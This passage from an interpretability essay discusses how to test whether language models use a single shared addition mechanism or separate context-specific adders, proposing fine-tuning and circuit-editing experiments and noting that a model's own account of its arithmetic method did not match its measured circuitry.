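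Suppose addition comes up in 1,000 equally common contexts. One model has separate adders that together cover 900 of them, so it scores 90%. A larger model has more adders, covers 990 contexts and scores 99%. A third model has a single adder but fails to recognise that 10 of the contexts call for addition, so it also scores 99%. The scores show that the second and third models are more accurate than the first, but not that the second and third work differently from each other.

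Asking a language model how it solved a problem doesn't reliably reveal the method it used. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1, but their circuit analysis found no such procedure.

### Tests that could separate coverage from unification

A behavioural test is more informative if it changes what a model has learned in one context and then checks for the same change in another. Researchers could train a model on plain sums with an altered addition table, in which 6 + 9 ends in 4. The model should then date volume 36 of *Polymer* to 1994 if it uses the same table for citations, or still to 1995 if it has a separate adder for them.

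A change that carries over would be stronger evidence than one that doesn't, because it is hard to explain without something shared. If the change doesn't carry over, the extra training may have added an exception for plain sums near the output and left a shared table intact. Vafa and colleagues' probe has a similar weakness, because how a model adapts depends on the further training as well as on what it had already learned.

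The causal test avoids this problem because it alters the circuit directly. Researchers could change the component that handles 6 + 9 and check whether the answers to plain sums, dates, prices and citations all change to match. Answers to sums such as 2 + 3 and to questions unrelated to arithmetic should stay the same. Lindsey and colleagues ran a partial version of this test when they made their swap in the citation, as did Feucht and colleagues when they removed 28 neurons.

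To compare models of different sizes, researchers would need to run the same interventions on each, including in contexts where the smaller model fails. If the larger model succeeds in those contexts by using the adder it already uses for plain sums, it has extended an existing mechanism to new contexts. If it still answers correctly after researchers remove that adder, it has probably learned a separate local solution.
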